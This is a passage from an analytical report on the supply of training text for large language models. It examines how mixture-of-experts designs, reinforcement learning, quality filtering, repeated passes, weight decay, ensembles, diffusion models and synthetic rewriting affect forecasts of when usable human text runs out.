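Smaller models have moved further from the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that among models with downloadable parameters, training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. If the largest runs followed this trend while their compute grew fivefold a year, their demand for text would grow by a factor of √(5 × 3.1), or almost four, each year. The 2024 paper found that datasets had grown only about 2.4 times a year. But part of the apparent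 overtraining comes from a change in how developers build models, which alters the optimal ratio.

### How sparse models change the ratio

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, replace some of a dense model's layers with groups of smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of the experts in a group. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

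The compute formula uses the active parameter count because inactive parameters do no arithmetic. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) uses the standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, and adds the cost of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates a token to earlier ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the active count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI lists. The total count would give a figure 18 times too high. Whether the model looks overtrained also depends on which count is used, since it had 22 training tokens per total parameter but 400 per active parameter.

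Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models with different shares of inactive experts on fixed compute budgets. As this share rose, the best model had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. Each token then took fewer operations, so the model could train on more tokens with the same compute, and its loss was lower. Sparse models therefore use compute more efficiently, but they need more text to do so.

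Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, put numbers on the effect. They trained over 280 models, each sparse one sending every token to a single expert, and fitted a formula for the loss in terms of active parameters, tokens and the number of experts. Dividing the best number of tokens by the best number of active parameters gives these ratios:

| Training compute | Dense model | 8 experts | 32 experts | Ratio for 32 experts relative to dense |
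|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 5.7 | 17 | 37 | 6.5 times |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 5.1 | 12 | 20 | 4.0 times |
| 10²² FLOP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 11 | 2.4 times |

The dense ratios are about a quarter of Chinchilla's, so comparing values across a row is more informative than the values themselves. A model with 32 experts needs about 2.6 times as much text as a dense model with the same compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but only 1.5 times as much at 10²² FLOP.

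Two papers support the direction of the effect. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports new training runs in which greater sparsity lowered the best number of active parameters at all five budgets. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also finds that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts, but it draws on Ludziejewski and colleagues' results, so it is less independent evidence.

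The size of the effect at frontier scale is much less certain. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' results, the gap between sparse and dense models narrows as compute grows, and if that continued, it would mostly disappear well before 10²⁶ FLOP. Abnar and colleagues report the opposite trend, in which the optimal number of active parameters falls faster with sparsity at larger compute budgets. Neither trend can be safely extrapolated. Ludziejewski and colleagues' largest model had only 2.7 billion active parameters, so even the last row of the table goes beyond the models they trained.

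Nesov assumes that the gap persists. From a chart by Abnar and colleagues, he reads that the optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times the dense ratio when 1 in 8 experts is active, and six times when 1 in 32 is, as in models like DeepSeek-V3. Multiplying Meta's dense optimum of 40 by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he thought possible in 2026 with the chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would need 400 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion.

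Under Nesov's assumptions, the entire effective stock would support a compute-optimal sparse run a twelfth the size of Epoch AI's ceiling. If sparse models need little more text than dense ones at that scale, the ceiling stays near 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With compute growing fivefold a year, the difference equals about a year and a half of growth. The assumption about how much text sparse models need probably has the weakest experimental support of those on the demand side, yet the paper's calculation uses 20 tokens per parameter throughout.

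A lower ceiling in FLOP doesn't mean an equally large drop in capability, because sparse models reach a lower loss than dense ones with the same compute. The change also makes recent models look less wasteful, though it doesn't alter how much text they used. DeepSeek-V3 had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, but only about 1.7 times the optimum that Nesov suggests for a model of its sparsity.

### Compute that goes to reinforcement learning

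The C in the formula covers only pretraining compute. A model's total training compute used to be a safe substitute because most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in later training, according to Epoch AI. That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to expand reinforcement learning, a form of reasoning training that needs little human text.

Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, if a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training. Epoch AI treats the factor of ten as rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

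GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest example. Epoch AI concluded that it very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the GPT series. Epoch says OpenAI expanded reinforcement learning on a smaller model because this improved performance more for the money. Doing the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage with competitors close behind. OpenAI has not confirmed the compute figures, so the conclusion depends on outside estimates.

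Earlier GPT models each used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need 58 trillion tokens. Nesov puts GPT-4.5 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would need about 32 trillion tokens at the same ratio, and GPT-5 presumably needed fewer.

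The slowdown extended beyond OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of five times a year would have multiplied training compute by more than 50 over that period. The fivefold trend tracks the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming rival models. Forecasts based on that trend therefore estimate how much text the largest training runs would need, but the leading products of 2025 came from smaller runs.

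Shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning delays the exhaustion date, but perhaps only once. Cutting pretraining compute tenfold reduces the text required by a factor of about three (√10) and delays exhaustion by 1.4 years if compute then grows fivefold a year as before. If developers settled on spending half their compute on reinforcement learning, the delay would be about five months. The delay would keep growing only if reinforcement learning kept taking a larger share of compute.

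In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the shift to end soon. By one estimate, compute for this later stage was growing tenfold every four months. Epoch AI doubted that such rapid growth could last much more than a year, because once the stage is as large as pretraining, expanding it further becomes as expensive as expanding the whole run. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but a figure for its total compute would not show how much text it needed, because, as Epoch AI acknowledged, renewed growth could come from either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

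### Larger models on the same text

A developer that has used the whole stock can still train a larger model on the same text, with fewer tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Villalobos and colleagues examined this in a toy model with 300 trillion tokens and the corrected Chinchilla formula. It starts with a language model of 15 trillion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, trained with 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

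At the formula's own optimum, the loss terms for limited size and limited text are almost equal, with the size term about 1.05 times the text term. A larger model shrinks only the size term, so even an infinitely large one can only cut the removable loss (the sum of the two) roughly in half. If text were unlimited, a developer could shrink both terms together, and the removable loss would fall as compute to the power 0.178. Reaching the same loss that way would take

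2.05^(1/0.178) ≈ 56 times the compute.

This limit is the same whatever the size of the stock. The formula also gives the value of smaller steps:

| Increase in compute, with text fixed | Compute-optimal increase that gives the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 times |
| 100 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 34 times |
| Unlimited | 56 times |

Villalobos and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of up to two orders of magnitude, requiring two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They thought this could sustain progress, at a decreasing rate, for another three to six years. Their constants imply a slightly smaller gain of about 1.5 orders of magnitude for a thousandfold increase in compute, with a limit of 1.75 orders of magnitude.

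The first tenfold increase in compute is efficient, doing as much as a sixfold increase would with unlimited text. But it would take 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than five times what Nesov's $140 billion system could deliver, so developers might run out of money long before the gains level off.

The toy model also extrapolates about six orders of magnitude beyond the experiments behind the formula, and it treats repeated text as new, whatever the language model's size. If the formula holds that far, then after a thousandfold increase, limited text accounts for over 90% of the removable loss, and adding parameters barely reduces the loss.

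## Filtering experiments and what counts as usable text

A developer that runs short of text can train a larger model on what it has, and it can also accept pages it used to discard. The number of pages this adds depends on how strict the filter is, and researchers have chosen very different levels of strictness.

Developers at first judged text by its source, favouring books, papers and Wikipedia, and Epoch AI's 2022 category of high-quality text followed this practice. By 2024 Epoch AI's researchers counted text as usable if training on it makes the model better. To apply that definition, researchers have to train one model with the text and another without it, then compare the two, because they can't tell just by reading a page whether it will help. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) describes the current practice as measuring a dataset's quality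 by how well a model trained on it scores on standard tests.

Which text counts as usable depends on the tests used to evaluate the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article cannot be ranked against each other until a task is specified. The Apple study's filter ranks web pages by how closely they resemble test questions. Models trained on the top-ranked pages needed about a fifth as much compute to reach a given score as models trained on unranked pages.

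### Filtered web pages against curated collections

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiment that did most to change the definition of usable text. The team, which built the Falcon models in Abu Dhabi, made a dataset of 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl alone. Their software first blocked adult and fraudulent sites, stripped menus and adverts from each page, and kept only English, which left about 48% of the documents. Discarding spam and pages full of repeated lines reduced this to 23% of the original number, and deleting duplicates reduced it to 11%. The team deliberately left out Wikipedia and other sources that curated collections rely on.

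To test the result, they trained models of the same design on different datasets, using 27 billion tokens for each 1-billion-parameter model and 60 billion for each 3-billion-parameter model. They scored each model by its average accuracy on six tasks.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (curated collection) | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 (an older filtered web dataset) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
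| English pages from Common Crawl, before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The same pages after filtering | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb (filtered, duplicates removed) | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Epoch AI used the Pile as one of three datasets for its 2022 estimate of the stock of high-quality text, but here models trained on it performed worse than models trained on web pages that no editor had chosen. In longer runs of 350 billion tokens, models trained on RefinedWeb matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models at equal compute.

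The experiment provides less evidence about filtering than its reputation suggests. Removing duplicates raised the smaller model's score by 1.9 points and the larger model's by 1.6, while the quality rules raised them by 1.6 and 0.8. Applying the same rules to another web dataset, OSCAR-22.01, removed 40% of the text and slightly lowered the score. RefinedWeb's lead over C4 is also very small, and the team's later report, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), calls it inconclusive. That report limits the main finding to natural-language tasks, since The Pile includes computer code and web pages contain little of it.

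Even so, the result removed the reason for treating the supply of books and papers as the limit. If ordinary web pages can replace them after cleaning, the stock of usable text is some share of the whole web, and forecasters need to know how large that share is.

### Where 10% to 40% came from

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much text a developer can discard after the usual rules have removed obvious junk. They took 7.6 billion tokens of filtered text from Common Crawl's May 2022 snapshot and scored each passage by its perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss on the passage. Predictable text has low perplexity. They then kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the passages, from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained a new model with 124 million parameters on each selection.

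Training on the middle half of passages, ranked by predictability, worked best. When a 52-billion-parameter model scored the passages, this lowered the new model's perplexity on held-out text by 0.97% compared with training on everything. Training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Keeping the most predictable passages gave poor results, probably because much of that text is boilerplate.

These gains are small. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the best selections gained 1.5%, but some random selections also beat the full dataset, so part of the gain may be noise. Villalobos and colleagues noted that the pruning helped less than tripling the dataset would have. Discarding half the text, or even 70% of it, did not hurt performance, which is more useful for a forecast.

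Villalobos and colleagues based their range of 10% to 40% on these two studies. They took Marion's best selection to be about 10% of the original crawl, apparently because it was half of a sample that made up 20% of the snapshot. But Marion and colleagues drew that sample at random to save compute, so the 20% does not measure quality. For RefinedWeb, Villalobos and colleagues say that filtering removed roughly 30% of the text, but Penedo and colleagues report 50.8%.

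Epoch AI's range still fits the evidence fairly well after these corrections. If Marion's preliminary filters kept about half the text, as RefinedWeb's did, then keeping 30% to 50% of that half leaves 15% to 25% of the original. Epoch AI's range is centred on 20%, but its width is a judgement not derived from either experiment.

### How much open datasets keep

Developers of open datasets publish how much text they discard, which gives another check on the range. DCLM-Pool, a widely used starting point, contains all of Common Crawl from before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several standard filters to a random sample of DCLM-Pool.

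| Filter | Share of all tokens kept | Share of English tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% | 100% |
| Rules copied from RefinedWeb | 13% | 46% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 7% |

DCLM-Baseline is filtered much more strictly. Its builders removed duplicates and then kept only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a classifier trained on examples of good text, including explanations from Reddit.

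The filters discard much of the text because it is not in English. A filter that keeps 13% of the whole crawl keeps almost half of the English text. Epoch AI's stock covers every language, so the shares of English text in the last column are the better comparison, provided that other languages contain a similar proportion of good text. The RefinedWeb share is slightly above Epoch AI's range, and the DCLM-Baseline share is slightly below it. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's percentages apply to deduplicated text.

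Duplicates can distort these figures badly. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline, but 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. If 83% of the full dataset's 3.8 trillion tokens were near-copies, only about 650 billion would be distinct.

Applying the strictest filter to the forecast gives an implausible exhaustion date. The full DCLM-Baseline is about 1.6% of its pool. The same share of the indexed web would be 8 trillion tokens, which would move the date almost three years earlier, to spring 2025. By then at least one developer already had a dataset of 40 trillion tokens, so developers of large models must be using looser filters, more sources or model-written text, and probably all three.

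Strictly filtered subsets remain popular for smaller models. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two sparse models, the larger with 20 billion parameters, trained on a high-quality selection from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC web dataset. The selection had about 570 billion distinct tokens, and the models made four passes over it.

### Why no single threshold is best

A quality filter can improve a model trained with little compute but harm one trained with much more. A small training run uses only a fraction of the available text, so it should use the best. A larger run exhausts the best text and has to repeat it. Each repetition improves the model less, and at some point new text of mediocre quality becomes more useful than repeating good text.

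In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how the best level of filtering changes with the length of the training run, using models that match images to captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs ranked by quality, the top 10% worked best for runs that processed fewer than 100 million pairs, the top 20% for runs of 100 million to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. A popular filter that kept about 10% of the pool improved accuracy by 7.5 percentage points in a run of 128 million pairs. In runs of more than 450 million pairs, or about 35 passes over the filtered set, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better. Repeated data loses its value at a different rate in language modelling, so the shift toward weaker filtering in longer runs is more likely to apply there than the specific numbers.

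DCLM-Pool shows what the same choice looks like for text. Suppose a developer can train on the strict DCLM-Baseline (3.8 trillion tokens), on a looser version made with RefinedWeb's rules (24 trillion), or on the entire pool (240 trillion). At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of passes depends on the size of the run:

| Compute | Tokens needed | Passes, strict set | Passes, looser set | Passes, entire pool |
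|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 trillion | 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 trillion | 11 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 400 trillion | 105 | 17 | 1.7 |

In the first row, the developer should clearly use the strict set, because it has enough text to avoid any repetition. The run in the second row is about the size of Grok 4's, and the choice is close. The run in the third row is the size at which Epoch AI expects the effective stock to run out, and 105 passes over the strict set would waste most of the compute.

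Fang and colleagues tested something close to the second row on a much smaller scale. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. One group was trained for ten passes over a sample of DCLM-Baseline, and another for a single pass over a RefinedWeb-style collection ten times larger. Ten passes over the DCLM-Baseline sample gave the better average score on 22 tasks, but only after the researchers changed the training settings. Under the usual settings, repetition cut the score from 0.550 to 0.489. Doubling the weight decay, which keeps parameters small and so discourages memorisation, raised it to 0.523.

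This is good evidence that strict filtering can still help when the filtered text is moderately repeated. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which argues for the same approach with German text, compares about 3.6 passes over a strictly filtered set of 28 billion tokens with one pass over more loosely filtered text. Fang and colleagues thought, however, that when text is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over loosely filtered text would probably work better than many passes over strictly filtered text.

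### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues asked which filter works best when compute is unlimited. They took 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, applied five filters, and trained models of different sizes on each version until the loss stopped improving or their budget ran out. Some runs processed 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample.

For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered samples did better than the unfiltered one throughout. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually did better than all five filtered ones. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, about as much text as 110 novels, so its result is not very surprising. But the unfiltered sample also did better than the one from the loosest filter, which kept half the text.

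Adding documents made of random letters also did the larger models little harm, and adding documents with their words in shuffled order improved them after enough training. Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffled text still shows which words belong together. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris".

If these results held for real training runs and all text were usable, the stock would be five times Epoch AI's central estimate and the exhaustion date would move 1.8 years later. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole of DCLM-Pool could start to beat training on its RefinedWeb-style subset at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 20 times the compute at which Epoch AI expects the effective stock to run out. Some filtering would therefore still be worthwhile at the exhaustion date. Their estimate is a long extrapolation, because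 their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, about 1/24,000 of the pool.

Researchers agree less about whether larger runs need looser filters even when no text is repeated. Apple's researchers trained over 500 models and concluded that they do. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that the best share of an already filtered crawl to keep rises from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³ FLOP, though the 30% is an extrapolation because the scaling runs stopped at 10²² FLOP. If the trend continued, the best share would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a more conventional filter and found no clear trend in the best share after allowing for noise. Its researchers think extrapolation probably explains the difference. The case for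 looser filters is much stronger when the alternative is heavy repetition.

### The threshold in years

Epoch AI's calculation uses a central threshold of 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%. Lowering the threshold to 10% brings the exhaustion date forward by about 0.8 years, and raising it to 40% delays the date by the same amount.

The forecast should use the filtering threshold a developer would choose just before text runs out, when plentiful compute and scarce good text favour a loose filter. A run that needs 400 trillion tokens would require about eight passes over the best 10% of the indexed web, but only two over the best 40%. This is a reason to prefer the upper end of the range, which would put exhaustion around the end of 2028 instead of early in the year.

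The delay is probably somewhat shorter than that. Epoch AI's formula counts every token that passes the filter as equally valuable, but a developer that loosens its filter adds progressively worse text, so doubling the dataset this way helps the model less than doubling it with text of the original quality. A proper calculation would choose the filter and the number of training passes together, but Epoch AI estimated the two separately and multiplied them.

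All of these experiments are far smaller than a frontier training run. Fang and colleagues' largest models used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/26,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Scale matters more for filtering than for many other questions because the ranking of filters can reverse as runs grow. Small tests tend to favour strict filters, so a forecaster who relies on them will probably underestimate the stock of usable text and predict too early an exhaustion date.

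The choice of test introduces another error. Most filtering studies use short question-and-answer benchmarks, while Mohri and colleagues measured loss, and the two can give different results. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues in which a quality classifier could improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. Fang and colleagues also warn that a filter may remove knowledge that no benchmark measures, and that results from general web text may not apply to code or mathematics. Frontier developers could resolve some of these uncertainties with their own results, but they publish little about how they filter.

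## Experiments on repeating text and learning more from each token

Developers can get more out of filtered text by training on it several times. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast therefore multiplies the filtered stock by 3 to 5, based on a single set of experiments. In those experiments, reported in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same web text.

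"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" reports the most direct test, which compared two identical models of 8.7 billion parameters, each trained with the same amount of compute. One was trained on 178 billion new tokens and the other on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher. In runs with 4.2 billion parameters, scores on 19 language tasks also held up for about four passes before they began to fall.

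### What each pass is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. In the formula, each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and the constant R* sets that fraction. The best fit was R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. A variant that fitted the runs less well gave R* = 2.9. The table applies both values to 100 trillion distinct tokens, which is Epoch AI's central estimate of the filtered stock.

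| Passes | Tokens seen | Worth in new tokens, R* = 15.4 | Worth in new tokens, R* = 2.9 | Compute at 20 tokens seen per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 4 | 400 trillion | 373 trillion | 287 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 16 | 1,600 trillion | 1,058 trillion | 390 trillion | 7.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,639 trillion | 392 trillion | Unlimited |

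In the main fit, training on the text four times is nearly as useful as training on 400 trillion new tokens. Increasing this to 16 passes multiplies the value of the text by another 2.8, enough to cover 1.2 years of growth in demand, but the run takes 16 times the compute.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated from these experiments that the maximum gain is between 3 and 15 times. These figures appear to be the two constants. If so, they are slightly too low, because the constants leave out the first pass. With that pass included, the formula's limits are 3.9 and 16.4. The researchers then cut the upper figure to 5, because getting close to 15 would require a very inefficient training run and developers typically make between one and four passes. By the main fit, a gain of 3 to 5 takes three to six passes, and a gain of 15 takes about 38.

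Epoch AI's adjustment leaves out another part of the same formula, which reduces the effective parameter count of models that are large relative to the distinct text they train on. A compute-optimal run that sees 400 trillion tokens has 20 trillion parameters, four times the best size for 100 trillion distinct tokens. Under the formula, those parameters are equivalent to only about 16.5 trillion, so repetition helps such a run somewhat less than the token count suggests.

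The experiments also tested computer code as a substitute for scarce text. Replacing up to half of the training text with Python did not worsen results on the language tasks, so Muennighoff and colleagues suggest doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes over it. This advice is useful for a language with little text online, but there is too little public code to double a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of the public code on GitHub is less than 6 trillion tokens.

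### A second measurement

The formula can't describe overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The researchers fitted the formula only to runs in which they saw no overfitting, and one model trained for 44 passes did much worse than the formula predicts. Bryant (2026) proposes a formula that allows for overfitting in *Practical Scaling Laws*, and reports that it predicts the larger runs in five published sets of language-model experiments more accurately than earlier formulas do.

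In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (September 2026), Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition without such a formula. For each model trained on repeated text, they found how many new tokens would have brought a model of the same size to the same loss. Their main runs used models of 23 million to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes over the text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes when models were trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

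Under the 2023 formula, the average value of a repeated token falls to half that of a new one only after about 25 passes. This difference hardly affects the forecast. In Chai and Xiong's fits, extra compute on a fixed body of text stopped helping at just over five passes. Repeated tokens were then worth half a new one on average, so the text was worth about 3.2 times as much new text, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 3.9. Using the lower figure would make the exhaustion date less than three months earlier. Chai and Xiong also used no weight decay to limit memorisation, so their results probably understate how much repetition can help in a well-tuned run.

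Both sets of models are far smaller than frontier models, but there is some reason to expect the result to carry over. Chai and Xiong found that how much repetition hurts performance depends on the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. At the exhaustion date in Epoch AI's forecast, a frontier run would make three extra passes with five distinct tokens per parameter, a ratio of 0.6. At that ratio, repetition worsens small runs by only about 0.01 bits per byte of text. If the ratio predicts the loss at frontier scale as it did across the model sizes they tested, the frontier run should lose about as little.

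The effect of repetition depends on the type of text, however. Twelve passes over ordinary web pages still gave a better model than one pass, but twelve passes over code gave a clearly worse model than one pass. Code is more predictable than prose, and heavy repetition did more harm with more predictable sources. A multiplier of 3 to 5 is therefore safer for web pages than for a dataset with a lot of code.

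### Weight decay and ensembles

Other researchers have tried changing the training method so that a model learns more from the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* examines what a developer could achieve with very little text and unlimited compute. The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Under the usual settings, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the models worse, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

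Raising the weight decay to about 30 times its usual value removed this problem, and performance then improved steadily with model size. The researchers calculated that the usual method would need 2.1 times as much text to reach the same loss as the largest model with strong weight decay. They had already tuned the number of passes and the model size for the usual method, which made it harder to beat.

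They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model learns slightly different things from the text, so averaging cancels some of their errors. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters together did as well as the usual method does with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size.

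Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every model in it has to process every token. The researchers therefore had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, and trained a single new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Using it takes less compute than using the ensemble, but the developer still has to train all eight models first.

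Part of the gain from strong weight decay requires no extra compute. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, represented overfitting by a single term in their scaling law and found that strong weight decay cut that term by about 70%. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how the best setting changes with model size, the amount of text and the number of passes. On 100 million tokens, the previously recommended settings worked best at 10¹⁹ FLOP and gave worse results with more compute. With adjusted settings and ensembles, loss kept falling up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the largest budget they tried, and ended 0.15 lower, a 14% reduction in perplexity.

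### Diffusion language models

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a diffusion language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python. The model learned to fill in tokens hidden at random places in a passage, rather than always predicting the next token, so it had different tokens to fill in on each pass over the same text. With enough compute to process about 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 150 passes, it overtook a standard model trained under the same conditions.

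*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that standard autoregressive models do better near the compute-optimal point, but that diffusion models overtake them beyond a certain amount of compute, as the autoregressive models start to overfit.

Researchers also disagree about whether diffusion itself is what helps. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that standard models do as well or better when trained with similar random noise and with weight decay. Ni and colleagues had also tried adding noise to standard models, and found that it narrowed the gap without closing it. The disagreement matters less for forecasting text supply than for choosing a model design, since both accounts imply that some form of noise makes heavy repetition more useful. But better performance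 after 150 passes over the same text doesn't show how much new text the method replaces.

### Rewriting human text

Instead of repeating a document, a developer can have a language model rewrite it as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and train on the new version as well. Training datasets now commonly include such text. Rewriting may stretch the text supply less than it appears to, because the rewriting model may add knowledge it learned from other text. Part of the gain would then come from the larger dataset that model was trained on.

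Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, designed an experiment that mostly avoids this. They trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens, then used 7 million tokens of rewrites by a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. Training on the original pages alone made the models worse after three passes. At every model size, the best mixture of original and rewritten text gave a lower loss than the best run on original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest.

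Unlike most earlier work, Roberts and colleagues count the compute spent on rewriting. Reading a document and writing a new version takes about four operations per parameter for each token, and training on the result takes another six. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, a rewritten token therefore takes about 1.7 times as much compute as an original one. They don't count the compute used to train the rewriter, which is equivalent to one more pass.

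Their biggest model had 22 billion parameters and trained with 10²² FLOP on a dataset that was 32% rewrites. It scored 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for a model trained on natural text alone with the same budget (lower is better). This counts against an earlier projection by Qin and colleagues that rewriting stops helping above 7 billion parameters. The result is weaker evidence about training when text is scarce, because the experiment had plenty of original text and SmolLM2, the outside model that did the rewriting, had trained on 11 trillion tokens. About a third of the average improvement came from one test source, programming languages, which SmolLM2's training data covered much better.

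Rewriting doesn't seem to make the pages that filters discard usable. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) tested the method on Portuguese text and found that it worked best on text that was already good, though this pattern was weak in the smaller of its two models, which had 1.1 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting helped less when they started from a stronger set of web pages. The evidence on cost is more encouraging. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of rewritten web text for datasets of trillions of tokens, reports that small models can rewrite text well because rephrasing takes little knowledge of the world.

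### How much compute the gains take

The experiments differ so much in size that their compute is easiest to compare as a ratio. The last column below shows each run's compute divided by the compute needed for a single compute-optimal pass over the same distinct text.

| Method | Test | Result | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 8.7 billion parameters, 44 billion tokens | Loss 0.5% higher than with all-new text | 16 |
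| Strong weight decay | 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens | Equal to 2.1 times the text | 1,100 |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | Five models of 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens | Equal to 3.75 times the text | 5,600 to 11,000 |
| Diffusion | 1.7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens of code | Better than a matched standard model | 500 |
| Rewriting by a model of equal size | 3 billion parameters, 5 billion tokens | Better than the best run on original text | 36 to 290 |

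(The range for ensembles reflects 8 to 16 passes by each model.)

At Epoch AI's exhaustion date, the largest run would have a ratio of about 16, the same as in the four-pass experiment. It would be short of new text, but it would have far less compute relative to that text than the runs that produced the other gains. Reaching a ratio of 1,000 on 100 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers would reach that level about two and a half years after exhaustion if compute kept growing fivefold a year, or four and a half years after if it grew 2.5-fold. Rewriting text comes closest to being useful by the exhaustion date, since it already helped at a ratio of 36.

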